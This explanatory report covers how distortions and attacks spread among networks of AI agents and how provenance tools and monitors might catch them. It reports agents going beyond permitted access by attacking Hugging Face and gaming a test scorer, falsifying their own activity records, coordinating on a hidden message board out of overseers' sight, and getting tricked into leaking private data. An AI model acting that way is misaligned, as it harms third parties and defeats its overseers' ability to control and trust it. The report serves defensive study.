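Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, could post on a forum and exchange private messages. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, and many had weeks of history with one another. The paper reports four attacks that worked and some early signs of resistance.

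In one test, the researchers sent a single agent a message that asked it to share private data and pass the request on. All six agents in the test group received the message and complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, at the expense of the people the agents worked for.

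In another test, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and the agent that posted it wrote 108 of them. Some agents made up supporting details, such as that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions." One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

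The agents' responses varied more when the researchers faked independent confirmation. Three accounts controlled by the researchers told an agent about the same invented audit and named one another as references. Many agents tried to verify the request but asked only the accounts that had made it, then handed over information about their private conversations. Others refused, and one explained that several accounts making the same request did not prove it was authorized.

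An instruction's origin can also be lost as agents pass it on. In a fourth test, an agent received a short request to question another agent and rewrote it as a friendly questionnaire. The second agent answered with its user's medical schedule and other private details. It could not see who had started the exchange, and a filter that looked for the original wording would have missed the questionnaire.

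Cautious behaviour spread too. After some of the attacks, one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post on the forum. Other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research concludes that this privacy norm improved resistance more broadly. That is plausible, but the researchers did not compare these agents with others that had never seen the post. They also give no refusal rates, so the tests show that both kinds of spread can happen, but not how often.

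### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked another company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

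The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal package store, and on 8 July one of them worked out how to leave messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that had used this message board by 13 July. They posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

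Most attackers wanted to learn how ExploitGym's scoring program worked so they could trick it. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds switched to the attack. By that afternoon, about 60% of messages and files on the board were about the attack. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

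The attack grew out of a false belief. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden strings without breaking into anything. They thought the scoring program would read a record of their actions and fail them for calculating the strings, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so they could have passed by submitting them. About ten hours after the board began, its founder passed the belief to a newcomer, which later coordinated large parts of the cheating.

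The agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, so some of their agreement on this belief came from a shared document as well as from messages. Other beliefs on the board had different outcomes, depending on how easily the agents could test them.

| Belief | How agents could test it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden strings can be calculated | Retrieve one and compare | One agent did, and the two matched |
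| A lack of memory makes agents' workspaces restart | Compare reports of restarts | Agents found counterexamples and largely dropped the idea |
| Restarts follow a regular schedule | Wait for the predicted time | Agents disproved one prediction, but a later one led others to rush their plans |
| The scoring program reads agents' records | Submit an answer, which ends the agent's run | Agents kept acting on the false belief |

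The board thus corrected some errors quickly, but not the one that mattered most, which was the hardest to test.

### Did reading the messages spread the behaviour?

Agents used credentials and attack methods that other agents had found and shared in messages. METR concludes that the group reached milestones its members probably could not have reached alone.

There is also some evidence of direct copying. Two agents separately thought of creating a personal inbox on the board. Later, another agent looked at an existing inbox and wrote in its reasoning that it would use the new convention. At least three agents also seem to have found versions of a technique for falsifying parts of their own activity records, but others did not widely adopt them. A fourth agent then posted a reusable version, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified something in their records.

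The timing suggests that the messages also made agents more willing to attack, though this is harder to establish. The share of agents on the board that took part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after an agent confirmed that the data-extraction method worked. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue, citing its impossible task and "peers doing it."

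METR had no comparison group, however. Its records cover agents that used the board, so they don't show what similar agents would have done with the same credentials and methods but without messages about what others were doing. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal OpenAI model. They may have made the same choice because they shared a model and a problem, just as Luna's agents in the simulated market all sold in response to the same headline.

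Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so the agents that read the messages were probably more receptive to them than a typical agent. He still thinks that peers' actions spread the behaviour, but writes that the strength of the effect is "not yet clear." He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and others, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate, though he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

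The agents' stated reasons are mixed. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
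| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

Most agents therefore expected some benefit for their own task. But the reasons overlap, and an agent could have learned from the board that Hugging Face might hold useful information. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

Training may explain part of the cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinator was an important reason they deferred to others. An agent trained this way might treat a stranger's message as an assignment even if the message didn't persuade it.

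Messages sometimes restrained agents as well. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use, and asked the board for permission. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent decided not to send the email. At least one other agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

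METR's conclusions have limits too. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered events only up to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that any removal important to its conclusions is noted there. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them.

### Detection tools that learn from one another's labels

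Security teams monitor computers and networks with detection tools, and many of their alerts are false alarms. A company could have an AI agent label past alerts as attacks or false alarms, then train a new tool on those labels.

Suppose a company's agent reviews 100 real attacks and labels 10 of them, all of an unfamiliar kind, as false alarms. A new tool trained on those labels may learn to ignore attacks of that kind. If the company tests the tool against the agent's labels, the tool can score 100% while missing all 10. The error could then pass to any later tool that trains on the new tool's labels.

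Human review may not break this loop. If staff investigate only the alerts the tool marks as attacks, they will correct its false alarms but never see the attacks it missed. They would also have to investigate a random sample of the alerts it dismissed.

Evidence that detection tools copy one another goes back to at least 2010, when the antivirus company Kaspersky deliberately marked ten harmless files as malicious and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a website that shows many scanners' verdicts on a file. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies' products were flagging files from the set. This shows that a false label can spread between tools without a fresh check, but the tools were not language-model agents. No public study appears to have followed an error through several generations of AI detection tools, so the full training loop remains hypothetical.

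METR encountered a milder version of the problem, without any retraining. It had GPT-5.6 Sol label passages in the agents' records, and other agents used those labels to write summaries. An early search for deception missed the falsified records. A later search found them but still missed several cases.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second said the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other attacking agents on the message board had approved the change.

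### Flaws that agents can reproduce

Security has an advantage over many fields because an agent can often test a claim by running the software. If an agent reports that a certain input crashes a program, it can run the program with that input and attach the result. This evidence comes from the program rather than from another agent's text, and anyone with the same version of the software can repeat the test.

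Agents could try a shared method and report whether it worked, which may explain why claims about technical methods on the message board at OpenAI were so often right. But reproducing a flaw shows only that it exists, not that an agent has permission to use it, so accurate information made the attack more effective.

Agents doing legitimate searches for flaws can benefit in the same way. In Anthropic's search of 15 open-source projects, the agents that shared a forum and the agents that worked alone had only 12 findings in common, and Anthropic describes the two approaches as largely complementary. The 12 shared findings are better supported because the two groups worked separately. A separate agent judged the forum's findings, but its approval would be an external check only where it tested the flaw directly.

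The false React2Shell demonstrations could work every time on sites their creators had set up to be vulnerable, so repeating them there would confirm nothing about ordinary sites. A useful test runs the demonstration on an unmodified copy of the affected version and on the corrected version, where it should fail. If it succeeds on both, it probably demonstrates something other than the reported flaw.

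A project that receives many reports could require such a test and run it automatically in an isolated environment before a person reads the report. This would shift much of the work of checking from the reviewer to the sender. It would also delay or exclude reports of some real flaws, such as those that depend on rare timing or unusual hardware. A failed test can't show that a flaw is absent, so a project that rejected every report whose test failed would wrongly dismiss some of these flaws.

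## How can an agent tell where an input came from and whether to rely on it?

Agents have no test they can run on most claims. In the example of the company's debt, agent A took agent B's article as confirmation of its own wrong figure. With a reliable real-time signal, A would have known five things about the article.

| What the signal must show | What A would have learned |
|---|---|
| Who produced the input | Agent B |
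| What it was derived from | A's own summary |
| Whether it is independent of the agent's other inputs | No, because A's notes already hold the same figure from the same source |
| When somebody observed the underlying fact | At the end of the previous financial year |
| Whether anybody checked it | Nobody compared it with the annual report |

Knowing that B took the figure from A's summary would have helped A much more than knowing only that B wrote the article. The date of the observation matters too, because a new article can contain an old figure.

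The signal also has to reach A before A updates its summary, be hard to forge, and stay with the text when agents copy or summarise it. The warnings that legal databases place above court decisions may be lost in copying or summarising.

### Statistical watermarks

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. In the common green-list method, a program divides the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before the model chooses each token, using the preceding text and a secret key. The model is then slightly more likely to choose a green one. Anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count how many tokens in a text are green.

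Suppose a watermark favors half the vocabulary, called "green" tokens, at each step. Ordinary text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green ones and will reach 130 only about once in 75,000 texts, so a text with 130 is very likely to carry the watermark. In a 20-token message, the same share is 13 green tokens, which ordinary text reaches 13% of the time. Watermarks are therefore much weaker evidence in the short messages that agents often exchange. They also need some freedom in word choice, which a bare figure such as "$630 million" doesn't offer.

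Rewriting a text weakens its watermark even if nobody intends to remove it. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token. After a different model had paraphrased the watermarked texts, the detector detected 34.9% of those from OLMoE and 57.0% of those from a DeepSeek model. It wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased texts that had no watermark.

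Paraphrasing preserved the meaning much better than the watermark. On a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones score 1, the paraphrases scored 0.63 for similarity to the watermarked texts, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt. So when one agent restates another's claim, the claim can reach the next agent without the watermark. A summary would probably remove even more of the watermark, because it also shortens the text.

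*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's internal activity so that its writing has a recognisable signature. Paraphrasing weakened this signature less than it weakened a green-list watermark, especially in free-form writing. The method became slightly less accurate when the paraphrasing tool also rewrote the human texts, because some of them then resembled the model's output. Even a signature that survives paraphrasing identifies a text's writing style, not the origin of its claims.

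### AI-text detectors and base rates

An AI-text detector works without a mark from the developer. It is usually a model trained on examples of human and machine writing, which scores each new text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. GPTZero and Pangram, the detectors in the studies of chatbots' sources, work this way. According to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content acknowledges that forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation rather than a deliberate mark, is not yet mature enough to satisfy the law.

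How much an agent can trust a detector's flag depends on both the detector and how common synthetic items are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 items.

| | 40% of items are synthetic | 2% of items are synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items | 4,000 | 200 |
| Synthetic items it flags | 3,800 | 190 |
| Human items | 6,000 | 9,800 |
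| Human items it flags | 60 | 98 |
| Share of its flags that are right | 98% | 66% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it examines far more human items, so a third of its flags are false. On a site with no synthetic text, it would still flag about 1% of pages, all wrongly. Pew's detector flagged about the same share of .edu and .gov pages in early 2026. Many of those flags could be mistakes unless Pew's detector wrongly flags far fewer than 1% of human pages.

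By the same arithmetic, a missing watermark is weak evidence that an item isn't synthetic. Suppose 40% of items are synthetic, all the synthetic ones were watermarked, and another agent then paraphrased every item. With the detection rate for OLMoE and a false-positive rate of 1.1%, about 95% of flags would be right. But about 30% of the unflagged items would also be synthetic, not much lower than the 40% an agent would assume without the test.

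### What a perfect detector would miss

Even a perfect detector of synthetic text would not show whether a claim is true. Suppose 20% of synthetic claims and 15% of human ones are false. If 40% of claims are synthetic, a random claim has a 17% chance of being false. Learning that a model wrote it raises that chance only to 20%. An agent that rejected every synthetic claim would discard four true claims for each false one, and would lose corrections from other agents.

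Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not show whether claims are independent. It would flag five synthetic reports whether the agents each took their own measurement or all copied the same page, although there could be up to five independent sources in the first case and effectively one in the second. It would also pass five human-written articles that had copied their figure from a single chatbot answer.

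### Signed provenance records

A signed provenance record travels with an item and can describe its history. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and was designed mainly for media such as photographs and video. A signed record works in four steps:

1. The publisher's program calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the content.
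2. It puts the hash in a record, along with details such as the date, the tool that made the item and the earlier items it used.
3. It signs the record with a private key that only the publisher should have.
4. A reader's program uses the matching public key to check the signature, then recalculates the hash to confirm that the content hasn't changed.

A certificate from an organisation the reader trusts can link the public key to the publisher's name. The check takes a fraction of a second, so an agent could run it before acting.

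Of the four techniques, only signed records can directly show what an item came from. If three analysts' reports all list the same credit-rating report as their source, an agent can see that their agreement adds little evidence. A trading agent that waits for a second source could see whether the second outlet had copied the first. But this works only if the records list every source, because an analyst who leaves out the credit-rating report will look independent.

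The chain is also easy to break. Text copied into a message usually loses its record, and a summary has a different hash from the original, so the agent that writes the summary has to sign a new record that lists the original as a source. If each agent does this 90% of the time, a chain of five such steps will be complete only 59% of the time.

Bandara and colleagues propose signed chains of this kind for web pages that agents read. Each page would also state which of four levels of human supervision it had received. That would help an agent judge whether anyone had checked a claim, but the proposal is untested, and a publisher could sign a page that overstated its supervision.

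### Why a valid signature can support a false statement

Suppose the company's debt is $410 million, but agent A copies a figure from the wrong column into its summary and signs the summary. B checks the signature, finds it valid, and learns that someone with A's key signed this exact text and that nobody has changed it since. B still can't tell from the signature whether the debt figure is correct, because the signature would be equally valid if A had copied the right column.

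The signature can even make the error more persuasive if B takes "verified" to mean that the figure is correct. The CorMedix opinion, for example, was genuine but contained false quotations. Someone who steals a key can also produce valid signatures until the owner reports the theft and readers' programs stop accepting the key.

A signed record is more useful when it links to an external source. If A's record links to the annual report and gives the page number, B can open the report and compare the figures. The record makes this check quick enough for B to do before publishing, but the record alone doesn't correct the mistake.

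### Verified agent identities

A verified identity applies to an agent rather than to a single item. An operator or registry gives the agent a key, the agent signs its messages with it, and the recipient looks up who is responsible for the agent. Bandara and colleagues propose a simpler first step: having each web request name the agent, the person it represents and its purpose. But without a signature or similar proof, an agent could put any name in the request.

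Methods for identifying agents are further along in payments than in other uses. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two banks. It lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period. But Reid and colleagues describe identity registries and reputation systems for agents that meet on the open internet as largely immature.

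Tools need identities too, because agents increasingly use tools that other agents wrote. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers sign each release so an agent can check a tool's origin before using it. They also recommend treating a remote tool's output as untrusted, since even a genuine tool can pass on bad data.

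An identity system can make false corroboration worse if one party can register many agents. In a Sybil attack, one party presents several identities it controls as separate participants. Microsoft's researchers, for example, had three accounts vouch for an invented audit. Proof that the accounts were distinct would have made the request look more credible, but the agents needed to know that the same people controlled all three.

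A reputation score is meant to show how accurate an agent has been before. Project NANDA at MIT is developing a registry with scores for accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that if such scores come from agents' reports about one another, the agents could inflate or distort them. Even honest agents might rate another agent as accurate because it agreed with them, which would create a new feedback loop. Basing scores on comparisons of past claims with measurements or original records would avoid this loop.

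### How the four techniques compare

The table measures each technique against the eight requirements. It assumes that the technique works as intended.

| Requirement | Watermark | AI-text detector | Signed record | Verified agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced it | Which developer's model | Only whether a model probably wrote it | The signer | The agent, and perhaps its operator |
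| What it was derived from | No | No | If the signer lists the sources | No |
| Whether it is independent | No | No | If the records reach back to the original sources | Only whether agents share an operator |
| When somebody observed the fact | No | No | If the signer includes the date | No |
| Whether anybody checked it | No | No | If the signer includes the check | No |
| Arrives before the action | Yes, with access to the detection program | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the registry responds |
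| Resists forgery | Partly | Weakly | While the key stays secret | While the key stays secret |
| Survives copying and summarising | Copying, but often not summarising | Copying, but a summary gets a new result | Only if agents pass it on and extend it | Only if agents keep the signed message |

Combining all four would still leave gaps. Only the signed record covers sources, dates and checks, and it depends on the signer to describe them completely and honestly. Agents also have to interpret a label correctly, which Flux failed to do with its own user ID.

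### A gate that withholds unsupported claims

A program can block claims that lack support from being published, instead of passing information about sources to the next agent. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) tests such a program, the Active Provenance Gate. It is meant for groups of agents that debate a question and then have a model summarise the result. The summary may report an agreement that the agents never reached.

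The gate first collects the debate transcript, the documents that the agents retrieved and the agents' private notes. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes a summary. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checks whether each sentence follows from the collected material. The gate calculates a score:

provenance fidelity = supported sentences / all sentences

If the score is at least 0.95, the gate publishes the summary. Otherwise it returns the unsupported sentences for revision. If the summary still fails after three attempts, the gate publishes a divergence report that lists the unresolved claims and the conflicting sources. In a summary of fewer than 20 sentences, every sentence must have support, because one unsupported sentence would bring the score below 0.95.

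Masłowski and Chudziak ran 90 simulated debates in which a crisis committee had to divide a fixed budget, sometimes with conflicting data. They told the summarising model to look for consensus and gave it no explicit way to report that there was none.

| | High conflict | Low conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the first summary | 0.288 | 0.183 |
| Average score after revision | 0.617 | 0.586 |
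| Share of summaries withheld | 75.0% | 60.0% |

Revision more than doubled the average score but left it far below the threshold. The summaries that recovered kept 97.3% of their length, so the model had mostly rewritten sentences and not just deleted them. Masłowski and Chudziak suggest that an ordinary summariser works well when conflict is mild, but their first summaries scored even lower in that setting.

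The choice of checking model made a large difference. When Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and checked the summaries, it wrongly approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts an average score of 0.300 and rejected 63.3% of those that covered up irreconcilable positions. This fits the pattern that a reviewer adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the writer, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was also more capable.

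The main drawback is that the committee usually gets no agreed recommendation. In a survey, 33 people, mostly students and graduates, seemed to accept this when the debate had ended in deadlock. They rated their trust in the divergence report at an average of 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the ordinary summary, and 75.8% considered it more faithful to the evidence. In a milder case, trust was about the same for both. The gate also needs up to three rounds of writing and checking. Masłowski and Chudziak describe the computing overhead as low but give no figures for money or time.

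The scores need outside confirmation because an AI model decided which sentences had support, and no human checked its decisions. Some of the withheld summaries may have been sound.

More importantly, the gate checks a summary against the debate, not against outside facts, so a figure that one agent invented during the debate could pass. If three agents repeated the figure, the gate would not show that they got it from the same source. Xie and colleagues' program, which checks messages as agents exchange them, could stop such a figure earlier if its knowledge base contained the correct figure.

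### Do the marking laws cover agents?

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. They must also make available a way to detect it. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems on the market before then have until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

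The EU's transparency obligations leave out most text that only agents read. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give agent-to-agent communication as an example of exempt output, as long as no person sees it. Source code and its comments are also exempt, as are an agent's intermediate reasoning and web requests. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

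If A publishes its summary on a public website, A's provider must ensure that the summary is marked. The same text needs no mark if A sends it straight to B and no person reads it. A note in a shared memory is probably exempt too, unless staff can read it. The Commission expects marks on AI-generated summaries but not on translations or corrected grammar, so some rewriting by agents needs no mark even when people see the result.

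Where the duty applies, the mark only has to show that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The Commission says providers don't have to keep a full provenance chain. They also don't have to mark content generated before 2 August 2026, so older synthetic pages can remain unmarked.

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives providers one way to comply. Under the code, no single technique is good enough, and at least two layers of marking are needed where necessary, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice On Marking And Labelling* (2026). But National Law Review notes that one layer is enough for free-form text that can't carry metadata. Much of what agents copy from one another is text of that kind. The code also makes provenance information optional and gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their systems work together.

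California's AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems produce. Each disclosure gives the provider's name, the system's version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The requirement does not cover text, so it does not apply to agents' written messages.

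## How can a spreading distortion be detected and stopped in time?

Someone who can observe many agents at once can look for patterns while the agents run, such as 40 agents repeating a figure from the same article. A label on the article may show who wrote it, but not that other agents have just repeated the figure. Anderson describes how a hacking group, GTG-1002, got past Anthropic's monitoring in 2025 by having Claude divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. An accidental distortion can be just as hard to spot by looking at only one agent.

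### Four warning signs

Each of these readings can point to a spreading distortion, but each also has a harmless explanation.

| Reading | How to measure it | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Variety falls | Chance that two randomly chosen answers differ | The agents have found the one right answer |
| Agents become more similar | Average distance between pairs of agents' outputs | They are all responding to the same real event |
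| Repeated claims have one ancestor | Number of original sources behind the copies | The ancestor is the authoritative record |
| The gap from an external anchor widens | Share of sampled claims that disagree with original records | The records are out of date |

Suppose a large group of agents gives ten equally common answers to a question. Two randomly chosen answers will differ 90% of the time. If one answer grows to 91% and the others shrink to 1% each, two randomly chosen answers will differ only 17% of the time. This may happen because the agents copied one another or because most of them found the right answer. Upgrading the model could also lower variety. Chen, Tong and colleagues find in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that stronger models add less and less variety even though their individual answers are better.

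Comparing agents in pairs shows which ones change together, but agents that read the same news will change together without any contact. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* offers a statistical test that distinguishes coincidental links over time from interaction that helps a group perform its task. A monitor would have to adapt this test because harmful copying doesn't help performance.

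Counting the original sources behind a claim requires records of where each report got it. A low count doesn't necessarily mean the claim is distorted. If forty reports take a company's debt from its annual report, they share one original source, but there may be no better one.

Only the gap from an anchor directly measures whether claims are true, but measuring it reliably requires checking many claims. Suppose 5% of claims are normally wrong and a reviewer finds 8 errors in a random sample of 100. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 13% of the time. It would almost never produce 80 or more in a sample of 1,000. A steady gap doesn't rule out a problem, because answers can stay accurate while drawing on a narrower range of sources, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

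### When a wrong result looks normal

A monitor could also watch what agents do, such as which tools they call and how often they retry. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* tests how well such behaviour reveals corrupted information. The researchers gave a team of agents 32 tasks with files such as spreadsheets, images and recordings. They ran each task with clean data and again with a disturbance, such as swapped columns or a changed unit, changing nothing else. They analysed 614 pairs of runs, using GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 235B.

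For each run, they recorded which agents acted, which tools those agents called and whether the calls succeeded, but ignored the wording and the numbers. They then counted the changes needed to turn one run's record into the other's and divided that count by the length of the longer record. The table shows the results for the disturbed runs.

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
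| Behaviour changed | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Behaviour stayed nearly the same | 4.5% | 15.3% |

An alarm triggered by any change in behaviour would have gone off in 80.2% of these runs. In half of those runs, the team reached the same answer anyway, and the alarm would have missed 28% of the changed answers. In one of the missed cases, a watermark on an image led the team to leave fractions out of a list, even though the same agents acted in the same order and used the same tools.

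These rates come from an artificial setting in which half the runs contained a planted disturbance. Most runs in ordinary use would not, so a larger share of alarms would be false. A monitor in ordinary use also has no clean copy of the same run for comparison. A team counted as "recovered" if its answer matched the clean run's, which could itself have been wrong.

Developers commonly check for failed tools, repeated retries, low confidence and high cost. These checks missed the silent failures because those runs proceeded normally and typically cost no more than clean ones. Teams that changed course and recovered typically used 1.5 times as many tokens. A strict cost limit could therefore stop a team that was correcting an error and miss a silent failure.

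Checking the content at each handoff would catch some of these errors. In the paper's illustration, a program misreads the headers of a revenue table, and an agent calculates growth that exceeds the company's total revenue. The team then takes nine steps instead of three trying to make sense of the result. A rule requiring growth to fall within a plausible range would have exposed the bad table early. But such a rule would not have caught agent A's mistake about the company's debt, because $630 million is as plausible as $410 million. Catching that mistake would have required comparing the figure with the annual report.

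### What the Contagion Tensor measures

Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, proposes a common measure of how strongly agents' outputs are linked. A tensor here is a table with three dimensions: the type of material (text or images), the agent and the time step. Each cell shows how far one agent's answers are from an even spread over a fixed list of categories. Liu averages the cells and compares the result with a baseline:

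coupling ratio = average distance in the tested condition / average distance in the baseline

Liu reads a ratio above 1 as amplified coupling and a ratio below 1 as a sign that outputs are converging. But distance from an even spread doesn't show whether agents agree. With five categories, an agent that always gives the same answer scores about 0.61, so five such agents average 0.61 whether they all choose the same category or each choose a different one. Liu also defines a pairwise version that avoids this problem, but the paper gives two conflicting sets of results for it.

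The paper includes an audit that weakens several of its claims. In a simulation without language models, images appeared to amplify coupling, with an average ratio of 1.40 compared with 0.84 for text. When Liu switched off the one part of the simulator that treated images differently, the ratio for images fell to 0.87, so the simulator's design had produced the effect. Another claim, that connections between agents amplify coupling, was not statistically significant (p = 0.59). A third had no measured baseline, and estimates of the effect of memory ranged from 0 to 15 across versions of the experiment.

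Liu tested only 5 of 11 conditions on real models. When agents with identical instructions exchanged text, the ratio stayed close to 1, so they did not converge as the simulated agents had. The ratio fell to 0.88 when the agents had different personas. However, the program regularly mixed 30% of the group's average into each agent's answers, which would pull the agents together whatever the models did.

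GPT-4o-mini reached a ratio of 1.72 with real images, which Liu treats as support for the simulation's prediction. But the baseline used isolated agents that read text, so the images alone could have raised the ratio. In the simulation, images raised it to about 1.5 even for agents that couldn't communicate.

The ratio also does not measure content, and there is no independent measure of coupling to check it against. It is too uncertain to use as an alarm, but the audit's method would help any monitor. An operator who notices agents becoming more similar can rerun them on the same inputs with their messages blocked. If they become just as similar, their messages are probably not the cause.

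### How much time is there to act?

A correct alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Counting from the start of the distortion, the condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to halt < time to reach a harmful size

Suppose one agent adopts a false claim and the number of agents that hold it doubles every round. The operator must stop the spread before it reaches 64 agents, which would happen after six rounds. A monitor raises an alarm when eight agents repeat the claim, after three rounds. The operator then has three rounds to decide how to respond and halt the spread. The table applies this example to loops of different speeds, with round times chosen for illustration.

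| Loop | One round | Time to reach 64 | Time left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| Published pages that agents retrieve | 4 hours | 1 day | 12 hours |
| Models trained on other models' outputs | 3 months | 18 months | 9 months |

If a person needs 15 minutes to assess the alarm and five minutes to stop the agents, they can halt the retrieval loop in time, provided somebody is on duty. The message loop runs 120 rounds in those 20 minutes, so its halt has to be automatic, like the trading halts that bypass the language model.

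A more sensitive monitor that raised the alarm at four agents instead of eight would give the operator only one more round, which is ten seconds in the message loop, and would probably produce more false alarms. Slowing the loop can help more. If each message waited a minute before delivery, the operator would have three and a half minutes after the alarm at eight agents instead of 30 seconds, but all legitimate messages would be delayed too.

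When models train on one another's outputs, developers have months to decide what to do but few chances to detect the problem. They may be able to measure the effect only when a new model is ready, which in this example gives them three measurements before the alarm. Stopping the distortion also takes longer, because canceling the next training run doesn't remove the error from models already in use.

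Detection was slow at OpenAI, which, according to Anderson, had deliberately disabled monitoring systems during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Better detection would have helped little when agents in the AI Village hunted for an invented mailing list, because people already knew about the error but were slow to stop the agents. Reid and colleagues report that each agent lost more than eight hours of working time before a person ended the search.

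Some harm happens in a single step. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent makes a binding commitment to another organisation or sends it data, the agent's own organisation can't reverse this alone. A monitor that waits for a pattern across eight agents would detect the harm too late, so such actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

### Choosing a response

An operator can isolate a suspect claim or agent, restore the system to an earlier state, add fresh data or halt the agents, but none of these fully solves the problem.

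| Response | What it does | What may remain | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Keeps other agents from reading the suspect material | Copies that agents already hold | Agents lose access to true information |
| Rollback | Restores memories and files from an earlier checkpoint | Payments, messages and pages outside the system | Good work done since the checkpoint |
| Fresh data | Gives agents new measurements or original records | Old copies, if agents prefer them | The price of collecting and checking the data |
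| Halt | Stops the agents from acting | The error, which can spread again after a restart | All the agents' work stops |

A rollback removes an error only if it restores the system to a point before the error entered. The trace study's logs show when a team's behaviour first changed, but the error may have entered several steps earlier. The logs also record which earlier items each output used. The researchers suggest tracing these links backwards to find likely origins, then replaying the run without each suspect item to test whether it was the cause. An operator could also use the links to find later outputs that depended on that item, discard them and keep the rest.

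A halt can also be incomplete, because a coordinating agent may have started others that continue after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal on to all of them and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal fails. Clearing a shared channel may not help for long either. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without having detected it, and the agents eventually set it up again.

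Bringing in fresh data is slower, but it addresses the cause when agents have no outside source to check their outputs against. Reid and colleagues suggest checking facts and key terms against outside sources periodically, without waiting for an alarm. They also recommend that shared files distinguish verified from generated material, so agents can give the verified material more weight.

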